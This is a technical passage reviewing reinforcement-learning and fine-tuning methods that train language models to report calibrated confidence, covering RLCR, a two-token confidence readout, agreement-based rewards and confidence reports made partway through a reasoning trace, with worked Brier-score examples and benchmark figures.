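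Suppose a model is right 30% of the time on some type of problem, but reports a confidence of 0.95 in 98% of its attempts and 0.30 in the other 2%. Under the Brier term, reporting 0.30 has an average penalty of 0.21, compared with 0.63 for reporting 0.95. But the training signal toward 0.30 is only about 0.008, which is its frequency (0.02) times the gap between its penalty and the model's average penalty (0.41). If the model reported both values equally often, the signal would be about 0.106, or thirteen times stronger. There is also an 85% chance that no attempt in a group of eight reports 0.30, and such a group contains no evidence that 0.30 would have been better.

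When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, ECE fell during training but AUROC did not rise. They conclude that the model mostly moved probability among a few confidence values that it used often. From an easier mathematics benchmark to a harder one, its accuracy dropped by 39.1% but its average confidence dropped by only 9.7%. In their final evaluation, however, the RLCR-trained model had an AUROC of 0.82 across eight mathematics benchmarks, compared with 0.72 for the untrained model.

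Their solution is to use supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning to teach the model to use the whole range of confidence values. They sample 50 responses to each question and replace each stated confidence with the average of the question's success rate and the response's own correctness. They then draw equal numbers of responses for each confidence value. They train the model on the confidence values in all of these responses but on the reasoning only in the correct ones, so it doesn't learn to repeat mistakes. With this step, RLCR's ECE on mathematics fell from 0.145 to 0.086, AUROC rose to 0.86, and accuracy rose from 65.3% to 67.2%. ECE and AUROC also improved for the other four training methods they tried, including DCPO.

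### Reading confidence without sampling a number

*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* avoids the problem by not having the model write a number at all. After the answer and an analysis, the method compares the probabilities of two reserved tokens, H and L:

confidence = P(H) / (P(H) + P(L)).

This confidence value varies smoothly with the model's parameters, so training can adjust it directly to reduce the squared error. If the confidence is 0.95 and the target is 0.30, training lowers the confidence even if the model has never produced 0.30. But the gradient contains the factor c(1 − c), where c is the confidence, so it is still tiny when c is very close to zero or one.

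A direct readout also removes noise. If a model should report 0.7 but writes 0.5 half the time and 0.9 the other half, the randomness adds 0.04 to its Brier score. In general, the added error equals the variance of the report.

On mathematics, the method reached an accuracy of about 75%, an ECE of 0.094 and an AUROC of 0.93 in the run that the paper analyses in detail. RLCR averaged 68.2%, 0.159 and 0.83 over three runs. Part of the gain in accuracy comes not from the readout but from giving more weight to attempts whose outcome differs sharply from the model's confidence. Without this weighting, accuracy was 72.1%, the same as DCPO's.

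The paper's control experiment raises the question of how much calibration rewards in general improve a model's ranking of its answers. For each of the other methods, the researchers replaced the number the model wrote with a probability-weighted average of the digits it might have written. This raised the AUROC of the model trained only on correctness from 0.78 to 0.86, slightly above the 0.85 for RLCR with the same averaging. In this comparison, the ordinary model ranked its answers about as well as the one trained for calibration, but random sampling of the digits had hidden much of that ranking. The ordinary model's ECE was still higher, at 0.19 compared with 0.16 for RLCR.

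### Rewarding agreement among attempts

*Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2026) trains a model so that the share of its attempts giving an answer can serve as its confidence in that answer, instead of training it to report a confidence. A correct attempt earns the usual reward of 1 plus a bonus equal to the fraction of the other attempts that agree with it. An incorrect attempt earns a bonus equal to the fraction that disagree with it. If five of eight attempts at the counting problem give the correct answer, 204, two give 210 and one gives 198, the bonuses are 4/7 for each 204, 6/7 for each 210 and 1 for the 198. Training should therefore concentrate attempts on the correct answer and spread the wrong ones across different answers, so that high agreement indicates a correct answer.

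The agreement bonus can't replace the reward for correctness. When Yu and colleagues used it alone, accuracy on HotpotQA fell from 19% to about 3%. Even the combined reward can favour wrong answers, because its weight on the bonus rises from 0.8 to 1.2 during training. At 1.2, if one attempt is correct and seven others each give a different wrong answer, the correct attempt earns 1 and each wrong one earns 1.2. At that weight, when all the wrong answers differ, a correct attempt earns more than a wrong one only if more than a sixth of the other attempts are correct. If the weight were at most 1, a wrong answer could never earn more than a correct one. Tan and colleagues derive the same limit for the Brier term. Yu and colleagues raise the weight late in training, when correct attempts should be common, but correct attempts might still be uncommon on hard mathematics problems.

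The experiments covered only factual questions with short answers. The method lowered average ECE over four datasets by up to 57% relative to the original model, and accuracy stayed within two percentage points of ordinary RLVR. Checking whether two attempts agree would be easier in mathematics, where a program can compare the answers. But each confidence reading required 16 attempts, which uses a lot of compute when each is a long trace.

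### Reports in the middle of a trace

Nearly all of these methods score confidence only at the start or end of a reasoning trace. RLCR and DCPO score a report that follows the answer, and the two-token readout is also taken there. *CALIBER* adds a report before the reasoning starts, and the agreement reward uses only final answers. None of these methods rewards or penalizes the confidence a model would report 30% of the way through. Progressive confidence shaping acts on the middle of the trace, but its reward depends on when correct answers appear, not on the accuracy of a stated probability.

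At any point in its reasoning, a model maximizes its expected Brier reward by honestly reporting how likely it thinks its attempt is to succeed, given what it knows so far. A developer could therefore interrupt traces at random points, ask the model for this probability, and score the reply against the outcome. *CALIBER* leaves reports at more than two points to future work.

In the closest existing test, Wang and colleagues gave RLCR models different token budgets on AIME 2026. With 10,000 tokens, ECE was 0.227 after ordinary RLCR and 0.110 when their fine-tuning stage came first. The improvement held at every budget they tried, so better calibration can survive a limit on reasoning. They did not test whether successive reports within one trace are calibrated or drift predictably. A model could learn to report accurate confidence in a finished answer of 210 and still be badly overconfident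 in 210 when it first appears. Anyone who wants to use such reports to decide when to stop a trace therefore needs to check them on graded problems at the points where they would stop.
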